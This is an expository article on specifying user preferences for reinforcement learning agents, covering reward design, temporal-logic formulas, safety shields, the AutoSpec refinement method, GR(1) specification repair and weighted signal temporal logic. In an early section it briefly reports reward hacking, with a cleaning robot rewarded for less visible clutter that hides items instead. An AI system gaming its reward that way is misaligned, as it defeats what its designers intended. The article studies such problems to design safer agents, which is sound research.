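# Learning Preference Specifications for Reinforcement Learning Agents

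## What a preference specification is and how the question arose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to play Go and poker, control plasma in fusion reactors and steer robots. When an agent acts near people, its designers usually start from rules that it must never break. A user may also prefer some of the permitted behaviours to others. A preference specification ranks those behaviours precisely, in a form that an agent can train on or a program can check.

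A robot that delivers parcels in an office building must never hit anyone, which is a safety requirement, and must reach the door, which is its task. Its owner would rather it kept its distance from people than hurried, which is a preference. In *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, a preference is independent of the task goal and concerns only how the robot reaches it. For example, the task may be to put a mug on the table, and the preference to turn the handle outward. Preferences also differ from safety rules. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, by Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, hard constraints determine which actions the agent may take, while soft preferences settle trade-offs among those actions and give way when necessary.

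### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it moves, where the people stand), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function r that turns each state and action into a number. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One run of the policy produces a sequence of states and actions, its trajectory. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

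J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to find out by acting what its actions do.

The designer must therefore express everything they want in r. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for every second it travels and p points for every second it spends within a metre of a person, without discounting. On one trajectory it takes the main corridor, arrives after 60 seconds and spends five of them close to people, so it loses 60 + 5p points. On another it takes a side passage, arrives after 90 seconds and comes near nobody, so it loses 90. The side passage scores higher only if p is above 6. An owner who wants a considerate robot has no particular reason to know that, and if the designer sets p at 5, the robot scores higher by taking the corridor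 and passing close to people.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) traces the trouble to the reward function's having to both define the task and guide the learner towards it. A reward given only when the robot reaches the door defines the task clearly, but the robot may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. Extra rewards along the way speed up learning but can create loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could therefore end up hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Exploiting such loopholes is commonly called reward hacking.

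Writing rewards is still largely trial and error, even when language models write the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several automated methods on simulated robots. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reward that came with the simulator, but at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the researchers also rated recordings of the trained policies. They agreed closely on whether a robot had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done it in the way they expected (0.54). Two raters are very few, but the gap is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to specify preferences, because a preference is about how a robot does its task.

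### Formulas and margins

One response is to write down what counts as success in a formal language and leave the numbers to an algorithm. Temporal logic adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, a common variety, G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step". Three formulas for the delivery robot:

- G ¬hit: at every step, the robot is not hitting anyone.
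- F door: at some step, the robot is at the door.
- G (near → X slow): whenever a person is near, the robot is slow at the next step.

The conjunction G ¬hit ∧ F door combines the robot's safety requirement with its task, and Jothimurugan and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for a robot in a warehouse. Formulas can also express order. If the robot must go to the door and then return to its depot, it has to move in opposite directions from the same spot in the corridor on the way out and on the way back. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot be different for the two trips unless the designer adds a memory to the state.

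The first formula is a safety specification in the technical sense, meaning that any violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. F door is not a safety specification, because a robot that hasn't reached the door after an hour might still reach it later. Adding a deadline ("reach the door within ten minutes") makes it one.

A formal specification of this kind maps each trajectory to 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't, and training aims to maximize the probability of a 1. Runs through the main corridor and the side passage both get a 1, and so does a run that takes all afternoon, because F door sets no time limit. A discounted reward is higher for earlier arrival, which adds a preference for speed that the owner in the example does not have. For runs of a fixed length, the formula is easy to translate into a reward of 1 at the end if the run satisfied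 it. But Jothimurugan and colleagues cite a proof that, for some formulas over unlimited time, no discounted reward written without knowledge of the environment is guaranteed to have the same best policy as the formula.

A continuous specification gives each trajectory a number instead of a pass or fail. For temporal logic, the number is usually robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). When d is the distance to the nearest person, the robustness of "always more than 0.2 metres away" is the smallest value of d − 0.2 during the run. If the robot's closest approach is 0.5 metres in the corridor and 1.5 metres in the side passage, the two runs score 0.3 and 1.3, which happens to be the order the owner wants. But a robot that waits in a cupboard until the building has emptied, and then passes the last person at 4 metres, scores 3.8,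 more than either. Robustness measures only the margin by which a trajectory keeps the rule, so it doesn't capture how long the owner would wait for another 2.5 metres of distance.

### How a shield works

An agent that is still learning can violate a safety specification even when the specification is written as a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield, a component that checks the agent's actions as it runs and blocks or replaces those that would violate the specification.

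The designer first writes a formula specifying that a 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and that its inflow valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, which follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule.

The designer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model with finitely many states. It may leave out details irrelevant to the rule but must include everything that could really happen. For the tank, it consists of two facts: between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. It omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent must learn.

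Next, an algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the agent, which has 602 states for the tank. The algorithm solves the game backwards, by a procedure that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates with a delivery drone. It first marks every state in which the rule has already been broken. It then marks each state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state, and repeats this step until there are none left to add. The agent can stay safe forever from any unmarked state, and an action counts as safe if it leads to an unmarked state however the environment responds. In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds at up to 2 litres a second, so 94 litres could become 100.

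The finished shield goes in one of two places in the loop between agent and environment. A preemptive shield sits before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A post-posed shield sits after the agent and replaces the chosen action with a safe one only if it is unsafe. If the delivery robot needs two metres to stop, a preemptive shield would remove "full speed" from the list well before a blind corner, even with nobody in sight, because somebody might step out.

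Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank, each in about two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Shielded agents also often learned faster, because fewer of their attempts ended in disaster.

A shield depends on the designer's model of which actions are unsafe, and when. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this model the main downside of their method. A shield can keep a robot out of every state that the model labels "collision", but it cannot make the camera recognise a person. If the model allows no safe action, no shield can be computed, and the designer has to relax the requirement. One option is a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number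 of steps is at most a threshold ε. Newer work reduces the labour of modelling. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model, so the user doesn't have to write or even read it, and the method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one from data.

### What a shield leaves open

In the notation of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield is a function ∇: S → 2^A, which assigns to each state a set of allowed actions without ranking them. The delivery robot's shield allows both the corridor and the side passage because designers want shields to interfere as little as possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, on the learned model and under mild assumptions, every safe policy stays available to the agent. The closer a shield comes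 to allowing every safe policy, the more choices it leaves for something else to decide.

The owner could try to add the preference to the shield as a stricter rule, such as never coming within 1.5 metres of anyone. But then the robot could not pass a person in a narrow corridor, and on a busy day it might not reach the door at all. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone tested with shields of different strictness. In each cell of its map, there was a 5 per cent chance that the wind would push it off course. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it learned to fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With ε at 0, it flew the long way round and earned less reward. Losing that reward may be justified to avoid a collision, but often it is not justified for a mere preference, and a strict rule applies however much reward is lost.

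Alshiekh and colleagues assign preferences to the learner. In their example of a self-driving car, the formula covers lanes, red lights and speed limits, while learning takes care of the "personal preferences of the human driver", such as arriving quickly but driving smoothly. Their post-posed shield can also accept a ranked list of actions from the agent and carry out the first safe one. However, the agent gets its ranking from the reward, so the owner's wish is again encoded in p, the number that the owner did not know. Khandelwal and colleagues object that existing safe reinforcement learning does not keep preferences as separate objects that a user could edit. In their position paper, they propose subtracting a separate preference cost c, scaled by a factor λ, from the ordinary reward r, which gives r − λc. They list how to infer the right edits to the preference from a user's corrections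 or comparisons among the open problems.

### Ambadkar's programme

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), a two-page outline of doctoral work at Pennsylvania State University, uses "preference specifications" as a heading. It presents refinement, enforcement and adaptation as three parts of one programme. For refinement, AutoSpec makes a formula more detailed when an agent fails to learn from it. For enforcement, Ambadkar built two shields, SPARKD and RAMPS, for systems too large for earlier formal methods. For adaptation, D3PO trains a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes the user's preference weights as an input and changes its behaviour with them. He also plans to derive "continuous cost specifications" from the shields' safety analysis, so that an agent gets a graded warning instead of just a penalty after a violation. These would measure danger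 but would not rank two safe routes by the user's preferences.

In the AIhub interview *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), Ambadkar describes the same work as a series of extensions to the reward. Temporal logic lets the reward depend on history. Vector rewards then split it into one channel per objective, and the user provides a preference among them. He next wants to add history-dependent structure to the vector rewards. For safety, he plans to work with camera images, where nobody can write a constraint over raw pixels, and with denser cost signals. He also mentions large language models and better alignment algorithms as longer-term directions. The doctoral outline adds plans to extend D3PO with negative weights, which penalise an objective directly, and with preference functions that are not simple weighted sums.

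In both cases, the user provides the preference and the policy adjusts to it. Ambadkar does not address how an owner who wants the robot to keep its distance should turn that preference into weights. Most of the work on that problem comes from other groups.

Researchers disagree about how to specify preferences for an agent. Some keep the formula that the user wrote and refine or repair it. Others keep a safety formula fixed and learn weights for its parts. A third group learns the formula itself from examples and questions. A fourth, which includes D3PO, weights several rewards in one adjustable policy, and a fifth learns a reward function from comparisons between trajectories. The five groups differ on whether people can supply the preferences a method needs, how learned preferences fit with fixed safety limits, and how an agent adapts when preferences change.

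## Refining and repairing a formula the user has written

The most direct way to respect a user's wishes is to treat the formula they wrote as the authority. Software may then make the formula easier to learn, or keep it achievable when the world changes, but it should not decide what the user wants. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compare this arrangement to a compiler. The user describes the task and the learning algorithm fills in the movements, just as a programmer writes a program and the compiler chooses the machine instructions.

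Starting from a formula is practical because users often already have a sequence of steps in mind, such as flying to a building, taking a photograph and coming back. For a warehouse robot, writing a few waypoints may be easier than driving the robot along the route as a demonstration. A formula can also include a safety rule that applies throughout the task, which demonstrations do not express. With a formula, users do not need to set reward points by hand.

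A correct formula can still be of little use for training. AutoSpec, the software in Ambadkar's programme, refines formulas that are too coarse to learn from, and a method from Imperial College London repairs formulas that have become impossible to satisfy.

### SpectRL and its task graphs

AutoSpec works on formulas in SpectRL, the language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani designed. The user first defines predicates, which are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the door" or "the fuel is above zero". Four operators combine them into a specification:

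- "achieve b": at some step of the trajectory, b is true.
- "φ ensuring b": the trajectory satisfies φ, and b is true at every step.
- "φ₁; φ₂": the trajectory splits into two parts, of which the earlier satisfies φ₁ and the later satisfies φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂": the trajectory satisfies at least one of the two.

For the delivery robot that must go to the door and then back to its depot, the specification is `(achieve door; achieve depot) ensuring clear`, where "clear" means the robot is not hitting anyone. SpectRL covers only tasks that a finite run can complete, so it cannot express "patrol these rooms forever".

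Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, turn such a formula into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space. Each edge is a reach-avoid task, in which the agent starts in one region and must reach the next without leaving a set of safe states. "Achieve b" produces a single edge from the start to the region where b is true. "Ensuring b" keeps the graph's shape but removes trajectories on which b fails from every edge. A semicolon joins two graphs end to end, and "or" merges their starting vertices so that the agent can take either branch. The graph grows in proportion to the length of the formula, and a trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path from the start to a final vertex.

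The learning algorithm, DIRL, trains a separate policy for each edge and looks for the path most likely to succeed. It gives an edge with success probability P the length −log P and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path. If two consecutive edges succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their lengths are 0.105 and 0.223, and the sum, 0.328, corresponds to a probability of 0.72 for the whole path. DIRL trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's length, and it starts training from the states where the earlier policies leave the agent.

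The graph's only information about the world comes from the formula. In one of Jothimurugan and colleagues' examples, an agent in a nine-room building must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right corner and then go to the top-right one. The graph has an edge from the bottom-right corner to the top-right corner, although no direct path connects them. DIRL fails to learn that edge, so it uses the other branch. It has no such remedy for problems within a region, because it follows one fixed sequence of edges. Its designers concede that the best policy might need different plans from different states in the same region.

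### How AutoSpec narrows a failing task

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, wrap AutoSpec around a learner such as DIRL. The user supplies the formula and the success probability p that they require. The learner trains policies for the edges of the graph. AutoSpec then goes through the edges, and if a policy's success rate is below p, it samples trajectories from that policy and uses them to change the graph.

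Any change must be a refinement. Writing ζ ⊨ φ for "trajectory ζ satisfies φ", a specification φᵣ refines φ if

ζ ⊨ φᵣ implies ζ ⊨ φ, for every trajectory ζ.

The trajectories that satisfy the new specification are therefore a subset of those that satisfied the old one. AutoSpec has four procedures for producing such a specification. It tries them in a fixed order, from small adjustments of a region to changes in the shape of the graph, and retrains the edge after each. Take a failing edge from region u to region v:

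1. SeqRefine shrinks the target and the safe set. It collects the states in v that the sampled runs reached, draws the convex hull around them (in two dimensions, the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points) and discards the rest of v. It also takes the last k states of every run that ended in an unsafe state, draws a hull around those, and removes that area from the safe set. An agent that reaches the smaller target has reached v, and an agent that stays in the smaller safe set has stayed in the original one.
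2. AddRefine inserts a waypoint. It takes the middle state of each successful run, draws a hull around these states and replaces the edge with two shorter ones, from u to the waypoint and from the waypoint to v. Both keep the original safe set, so an agent that completes them has gone from u to v as the formula required.
3. PastRefine shrinks the source. It looks for a straight boundary between the states in u from which runs succeeded and those from which they failed, and makes the successful side a new region with the same incoming edges. An agent in the new region is also in u.
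4. OrRefine adds a detour. It finds another region w that already has an edge to v, adds an edge from u to w, and tests the route through w. Both legs must stay within the safe set of the failing edge, so an agent that takes the detour still travels from u to v without leaving that set.

OrRefine follows the subset rule even though it adds an edge, because every trajectory along the detour already satisfied the user's formula. The new edge only gives the learner a separate, easier task to practise on the way.

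Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four procedures produce refinements, but they do not claim that AutoSpec will find a useful refinement whenever one exists. They argue that no algorithm could guarantee both, because when the states are continuous, it is generally undecidable whether a given policy reaches a region with a required probability.

Their introductory example shows why a correct formula can be hard to learn. An agent in a nine-room building must reach a region called MID and then a region called GOAL. Part of MID lies in a trap that the agent cannot leave, while the rest has a clear path to GOAL. The policy for the edge from the start to MID earns its full reward anywhere in MID, so training does not discourage it from entering the trap. If it does so in three runs out of ten, the policy for the edge from MID to GOAL starts in the trap just as often and can succeed at most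 70 per cent of the time, however long it trains.

If the user requires 90 per cent, AutoSpec starts refining that edge. Neither a smaller GOAL nor a waypoint halfway to GOAL helps an agent that starts in the trap, but PastRefine does. It compares the starting states of the successful and failed runs, draws a boundary between them and keeps the part of MID outside the trap. AutoSpec then has the learner retrain all the policies on the new graph. The policy for the earlier edge is now rewarded only for reaching the part of MID that was kept, so it learns to avoid the trap even if the user did not know the trap existed.

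### Results with AutoSpec

Ambadkar and colleagues first tested the procedures separately in the nine-room building, with DIRL as the learner. They trained with five random seeds and estimated each success probability from 1,000 runs. For every test they built in the fault that the procedure is meant to fix:

| Procedure | Fault in the task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine (target) | The goal region includes a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
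| SeqRefine (safe set) | The shortest route goes through a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | The route crosses many rooms | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | The goal is unreachable from part of the source region | 40% | 80% |

In the test of OrRefine, the direct edge never succeeded, and the detour gave the agent a usable route. These gains are large, but the experiments did not measure how often the formulas people write have such faults. AutoSpec, as described, keeps a refinement only if the edge then succeeds more often than a threshold p, which the researchers set at 0.99. None of the figures in the table exceeds that threshold, so the experiments seem to have used a looser rule.

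A harder test used a grid of 100 rooms and a formula that required the agent to go from the start to either of two regions, then to a third, then to either of two more, then to the goal. DIRL alone almost never completed the task, but with AutoSpec it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then randomised the building for each seed, placing the start and the goal in opposite corners, scattering the other regions, and putting a door between neighbouring rooms with probability one half. DIRL alone succeeded in about 20 per cent of these runs. With AutoSpec, it succeeded in about 60 per cent according to the main text and about 50 per cent according to the appendix. On four out of five seeds, the main obstacle was getting out of the central region, and refinement raised the success rate at that step from 10–15 per cent to 50–70 per cent. The extra training took little time,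 raising the average length of a run from 240 seconds to 390.

The random buildings are the best evidence for AutoSpec because nobody designed their faults to suit a particular procedure, but they are still mazes on a flat plane. The only test outside such mazes used a simulated robot arm that had to reach an intermediate region and then a final one, around a wall it could not sense. AutoSpec removed the part of the intermediate region behind the wall, then kept only the positions from which the arm could reach the final region.

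AutoSpec failed completely with a different learner, LSTS. Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) designed LSTS, in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, to use fewer interactions with the environment than DIRL, which trains for a preset amount on every edge it tries. In LSTS, a "teacher" algorithm picks an edge and a "student" practises it briefly. The teacher then favours edges where the student is improving and drops those that look unpromising. On the 100-room task, the student never completed the edges to the last three regions. AutoSpec therefore had no successful runs from which to compute a smaller target, a waypoint or a better starting region, and it reported that it could not refine the formula.

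Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to the way LSTS spreads training over many edges at once. LSTS also drops unpromising edges, which may have made things worse, since those edges most need refinement. In either case, AutoSpec can make success frequent only if the agent already succeeds occasionally.

### Repairing a formula when an assumption breaks

AutoSpec assumes that the agent can satisfy the user's formula. But a formula can become impossible to satisfy after deployment if the world stops behaving as the user expected. Refinement cannot help then, because any trajectory that satisfies the refined formula must also satisfy the original. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) instead repair the formula and then rebuild the agent's shield from it.

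They use a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system guarantees that":

(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ GF J₂ᵉ …) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ GF J₂ˢ …)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side contains the system's guarantees (s). On each side, θ describes the initial state, ρ is a rule that must hold at every step, and each J is a condition that must come true again and again (GF means "always eventually"). A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies the guarantees in any environment that meets the assumptions. Software can check this and compute the strategy in polynomial time for GR(1), but for full linear temporal logic the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

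Their main example is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high, or the mine floods, and it must be off when there is methane, or it may cause an explosion:

- Guarantee 1: G (highwater → X pump)
- Guarantee 2: G (methane → X ¬pump)

One assumption is that high water and methane never occur together, G (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). While this holds, the pump can always satisfy both guarantees. If high water and methane do occur together, one guarantee requires the pump to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off. The shield was computed on the assumption that this could not happen, so its behaviour in that case is undefined.

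A monitor in Georgescu and colleagues' system watches for such violations. When it detects one, it pauses the agent, and a repair procedure takes over:

1. A learner weakens the broken assumption until it is consistent with what has just happened. For the pump, the simplest way is to delete the assumption. The learner uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples.
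2. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can, the program computes a new shield and the repair is finished.
3. If it cannot, the program produces a counter-strategy, an example of how the environment can force the system to break a guarantee. The learner uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat the exchange until the specification is realizable.
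4. The program computes a new shield from the result.

For the pump, the procedure weakens guarantee 1 to G (highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump), which requires the pump to run when the water is high unless there is methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and consistent with the observed events, and that any trajectory that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones. AutoSpec's theorem is the reverse, that an agent satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the user's original. After a repair, an agent may satisfy the new formula but break the old one, as the pump does when it stays off in high water because of methane.

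The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail, using ten random seeds. The reward penalised high water and the cost of pumping, so all scores were negative. The agent with the adaptive shield kept the repaired guarantees in every test and scored −765. A fixed controller computed from the repaired formula also kept them but scored −1,018 because it could not adapt its pumping to the price of electricity. An agent with a shield built from the original formula scored −747 but failed the test of the guarantees every time. Two algorithms that train the agent to respect a limit on a separate safety cost passed that test in about 1 per cent of cases.

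The other test used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification included the assumption that a dive uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test the submarine began using two units per step once its supply fell to 48. The repair kept the rule about oxygen and deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels, because the submarine could no longer reach those levels and return. It moves four units of depth per step and carries at most 64 units of oxygen, so a return trip to the third level, at depth 68, takes 34 steps and would now use 68 units. A return trip to the second level, at depth 44, would use only 44 units.

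With the adaptive shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen in the tests and scored 59 points on average, with a standard error of 20 over five seeds. A shield computed in advance from the repaired formula did about as well (76, with a standard error of 14), while agents with unrepaired shields ran out of oxygen almost every time and scored close to zero. The two algorithms with a cost limit were also safe, but they scored only 20 and 22. The researchers measured success only by the oxygen rule. They did not count rescues, which a shield keeps possible but doesn't make the agent carry out.

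Both tests used small, discrete models written by an engineer, and both changed the world in a way the monitor could detect immediately. Assumptions of the form "always eventually" are harder to monitor because no finite run can violate them. If the mine's operator also requires that high water always eventually clears, the specification is realizable only if we assume that methane will always eventually be absent for at least two steps in a row. The monitor can warn that this hasn't happened for a long time, but it can't prove that it won't happen again.

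### What neither method can learn from the formula

In his doctoral outline, Ambadkar writes that a refined specification "remains true to the user's original intent". His theorem supports only the narrower claim that a user who would accept every trajectory satisfying the original formula will also accept every trajectory satisfying the refinement. But a user may accept two trajectories and still strongly prefer one, and AutoSpec may remove the one they prefer.

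This could easily happen to the owner of the delivery robot, who likes the quiet side passage. Suppose the robot often scrapes the door frame there and the formula counts a scrape as unsafe. SeqRefine collects the last states of the failed runs, draws a hull around them and closes that part of the passage. The robot now delivers more reliably through the main corridor, close to people, and every run satisfies the owner's formula. The hull may also include places where nothing went wrong, such as the middle of a passage when the robot fails at both ends. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that their refined regions are not necessarily the tightest possible.

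In AutoSpec's test of the safe set, the agent gave up a short, narrow passage for a longer and safer route. Hardly anyone would miss a route that fails 70 per cent of the time. But with a threshold of 0.99, AutoSpec would also start refining a route that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, even though a user in a hurry might well accept that risk. The threshold is a preference about risk that the user has to supply as a bare number.

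A refinement also cannot restore anything that the user forbade by mistake. If the user wrote "never enter the kitchen" but meant only at lunchtime, AutoSpec can add to the forbidden area but cannot reopen the kitchen. GR(1) repair can relax a guarantee, but only when an assumption has failed and the system can no longer meet its guarantees, so it leaves a needlessly strict rule unchanged if the rule is still achievable.

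Repair is also difficult because a specification can usually be weakened in more than one way. When the mine has both high water and methane, the procedure could just as well keep guarantee 1 and let the pump run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that pumping in methane is "highly dangerous". This is surely right in most mines, but the formula contains no such judgement about explosions and floods. They then measure success against the repaired guarantees, so a perfect score shows that the shield enforced this choice, but not whether the operator would have made it.

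The search tries small departures from the original specification before large ones, so it would not discard every guarantee as soon as a problem arises. *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*, by Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, is the source of the repair procedure and describes the aim as weakening assumptions and goals gracefully. However, the smallest change to a formula does not always cause its user the smallest loss. *Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments*, by Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, presents an earlier method for software requirements that favours the least costly adaptation, but this method needs a source for the costs.

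Neither AutoSpec nor Georgescu and colleagues' GR(1) method asks the user anything while it changes the formula. Defenders can argue that this makes the results trustworthy, because a user who answers questions may be tired, inconsistent or mistaken, and a system that learns from the answers may drift from what the user wrote. AutoSpec's theorem rules out such drift. Poor sampled trajectories can make a refinement useless, but they cannot make it violate the original formula. The GR(1) method does give up guarantees, but it records each change in a form that an engineer can read. In *Seaquest*, the record shows which assumption failed, at what depth and oxygen level, and which two rescue goals the procedure deleted.

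The reply is convincing for requirements that the user means without exception. A user whose formula includes "never hit anyone" should want a proof that no later adjustment can weaken that requirement, and refinement provides one. The reply is much less convincing for preferences among permitted behaviours, because AutoSpec can remove the better option without invalidating the proof. For repair, the record comes too late to influence the choice. If methane is present in a flooding mine, there is no time to consult the operator, so the operator would have to say beforehand which guarantee matters more.

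## Learning weights inside a fixed safety formula

An operator who knows beforehand which guarantee matters more needs a way to record that in the specification. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, give each "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" in the formula a set of positive weights, which express how much each part of the formula and each moment of the run should count. The formula still determines which trajectories are acceptable, and the weights rank them.

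Most users could not supply these numbers, just as the owner of the delivery robot could not supply p. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns the weights from pairwise comparisons. An expert writes the formula, the user says which of two trajectories is better, and an algorithm looks for weights that reproduce the user's answers. The formula is fixed because some drivers would rather roll past a stop sign than stop, and a car that learned only from its owner's answers could learn to break the law. If the fixed formula contains the traffic rules, the answers can influence how the car stops but not whether it stops.

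### Signal temporal logic

The earlier formulas used facts that are true or false at each step, such as whether the robot is at the door. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses measured quantities that change over time, such as distance and speed. Its smallest parts are predicates of the form f(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s(t) is the measurement at time t. In the earlier rule about staying 0.2 metres away from people, f is the distance minus 0.2. The temporal operators have time limits, so G with the interval [0, 60] means "at every moment of the first 60 seconds" and F with the same interval means "at some moment" in that period.

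Because every predicate has a margin, a few rules are enough to compute the robustness ρ of a whole formula:

- For a predicate, ρ is the value of f.
- For "not φ", it is −ρ(φ).
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", it is the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂), and for "φ₁ or φ₂" the larger.
- For "always φ", it is the smallest value of ρ(φ) during the interval, and for "eventually φ" the largest.

The sign of the result shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, although a score of exactly zero settles nothing.

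Robustness is a crude way to rank acceptable trajectories. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a signal that must rise above 0 within five steps. A signal that reaches 1 at the first step and one that reaches 1 at the fifth both score 1, although most people who set a deadline would rather have the result early. Because robustness is calculated by taking minimums and maximums, the score also depends on only one requirement at one moment in the run.

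### Adding weights

In the version that Karagulle and colleagues use, the weights simply multiply the margins before the comparison. Writing r for the weighted score:

- r(φ₁ and φ₂) = min(w₁ r(φ₁), w₂ r(φ₂))
- r(φ₁ or φ₂) = max(w₁ r(φ₁), w₂ r(φ₂))
- r(always φ) = the minimum over t of wₜ r(φ, t)
- r(eventually φ) = the maximum over t of wₜ r(φ, t)

If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary robustness. If the weights of "eventually" halve with every step, the signal that succeeds at the first step scores 0.5 and the one that succeeds at the fifth scores about 0.03.

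The weights of an "and" are easy to misread because a large weight has opposite effects on satisfied and violated requirements. It enlarges the margin of a satisfied requirement, which makes that margin less likely to be the smallest and determine the score. If the requirement is violated, a large weight makes the score worse. The original definition by Mehdipour and colleagues avoids this reversal. It turns the weights into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies a violated margin by its requirement's share and a satisfied margin by 1 minus that share. With weights 4 and 2, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The weighted margins are 0.083 and 0.167 if a trajectory satisfies both requirements by 0.25, and −0.167 and −0.083 if it violates both by 0.25, so the more important requirement has the smaller weighted margin in both cases.

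Weights can also determine which violation is preferred when no trajectory satisfies the whole formula. In one of Mehdipour and colleagues' examples, a car must reach a goal within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of road, but the blocked stretch lies across its lane. The car can either drive through the blocked area or leave the lane, and both break a rule by the same amount. If the weight on avoiding the blocked area is higher, leaving the lane scores better. Georgescu and colleagues' repair procedure would have rewritten the formula in such a case, whereas with weights the formula stays the same and someone has decided in advance which violation is less serious.

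### Why an unsafe trajectory cannot win

Suppose the delivery robot's formula joins two requirements with "and": the robot must keep a minimum distance from people, and it must arrive before a deadline. The table gives two margins for each of four trajectories. The first is how many metres the robot kept beyond the minimum distance, and the second is how many minutes before the deadline it arrived.

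| Trajectory | Margins (clearance, time) | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (1, 3) | Score with weights (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −0.5, 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Without weights, A and B tie. An owner who likes the robot to keep its distance would choose A, and weights of (1, 3) also rank A higher, because A's weighted margins are 2 and 3 while B's are 1 and 9. An owner in more of a hurry would choose B, which weights of (3, 1) rank higher. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, and A ranks above B exactly when the weight on time is larger.

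C arrives earliest but comes half a metre too close to someone, and it has a negative score in every column. This holds for all positive weights because multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign. The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive if at least one is, so the weights also leave the sign unchanged at every "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", from the predicates up to the whole formula. Every trajectory that satisfies the formula by some margin therefore scores above zero, every trajectory that violates it by some margin scores below zero, and no answer from the user can reverse their order.

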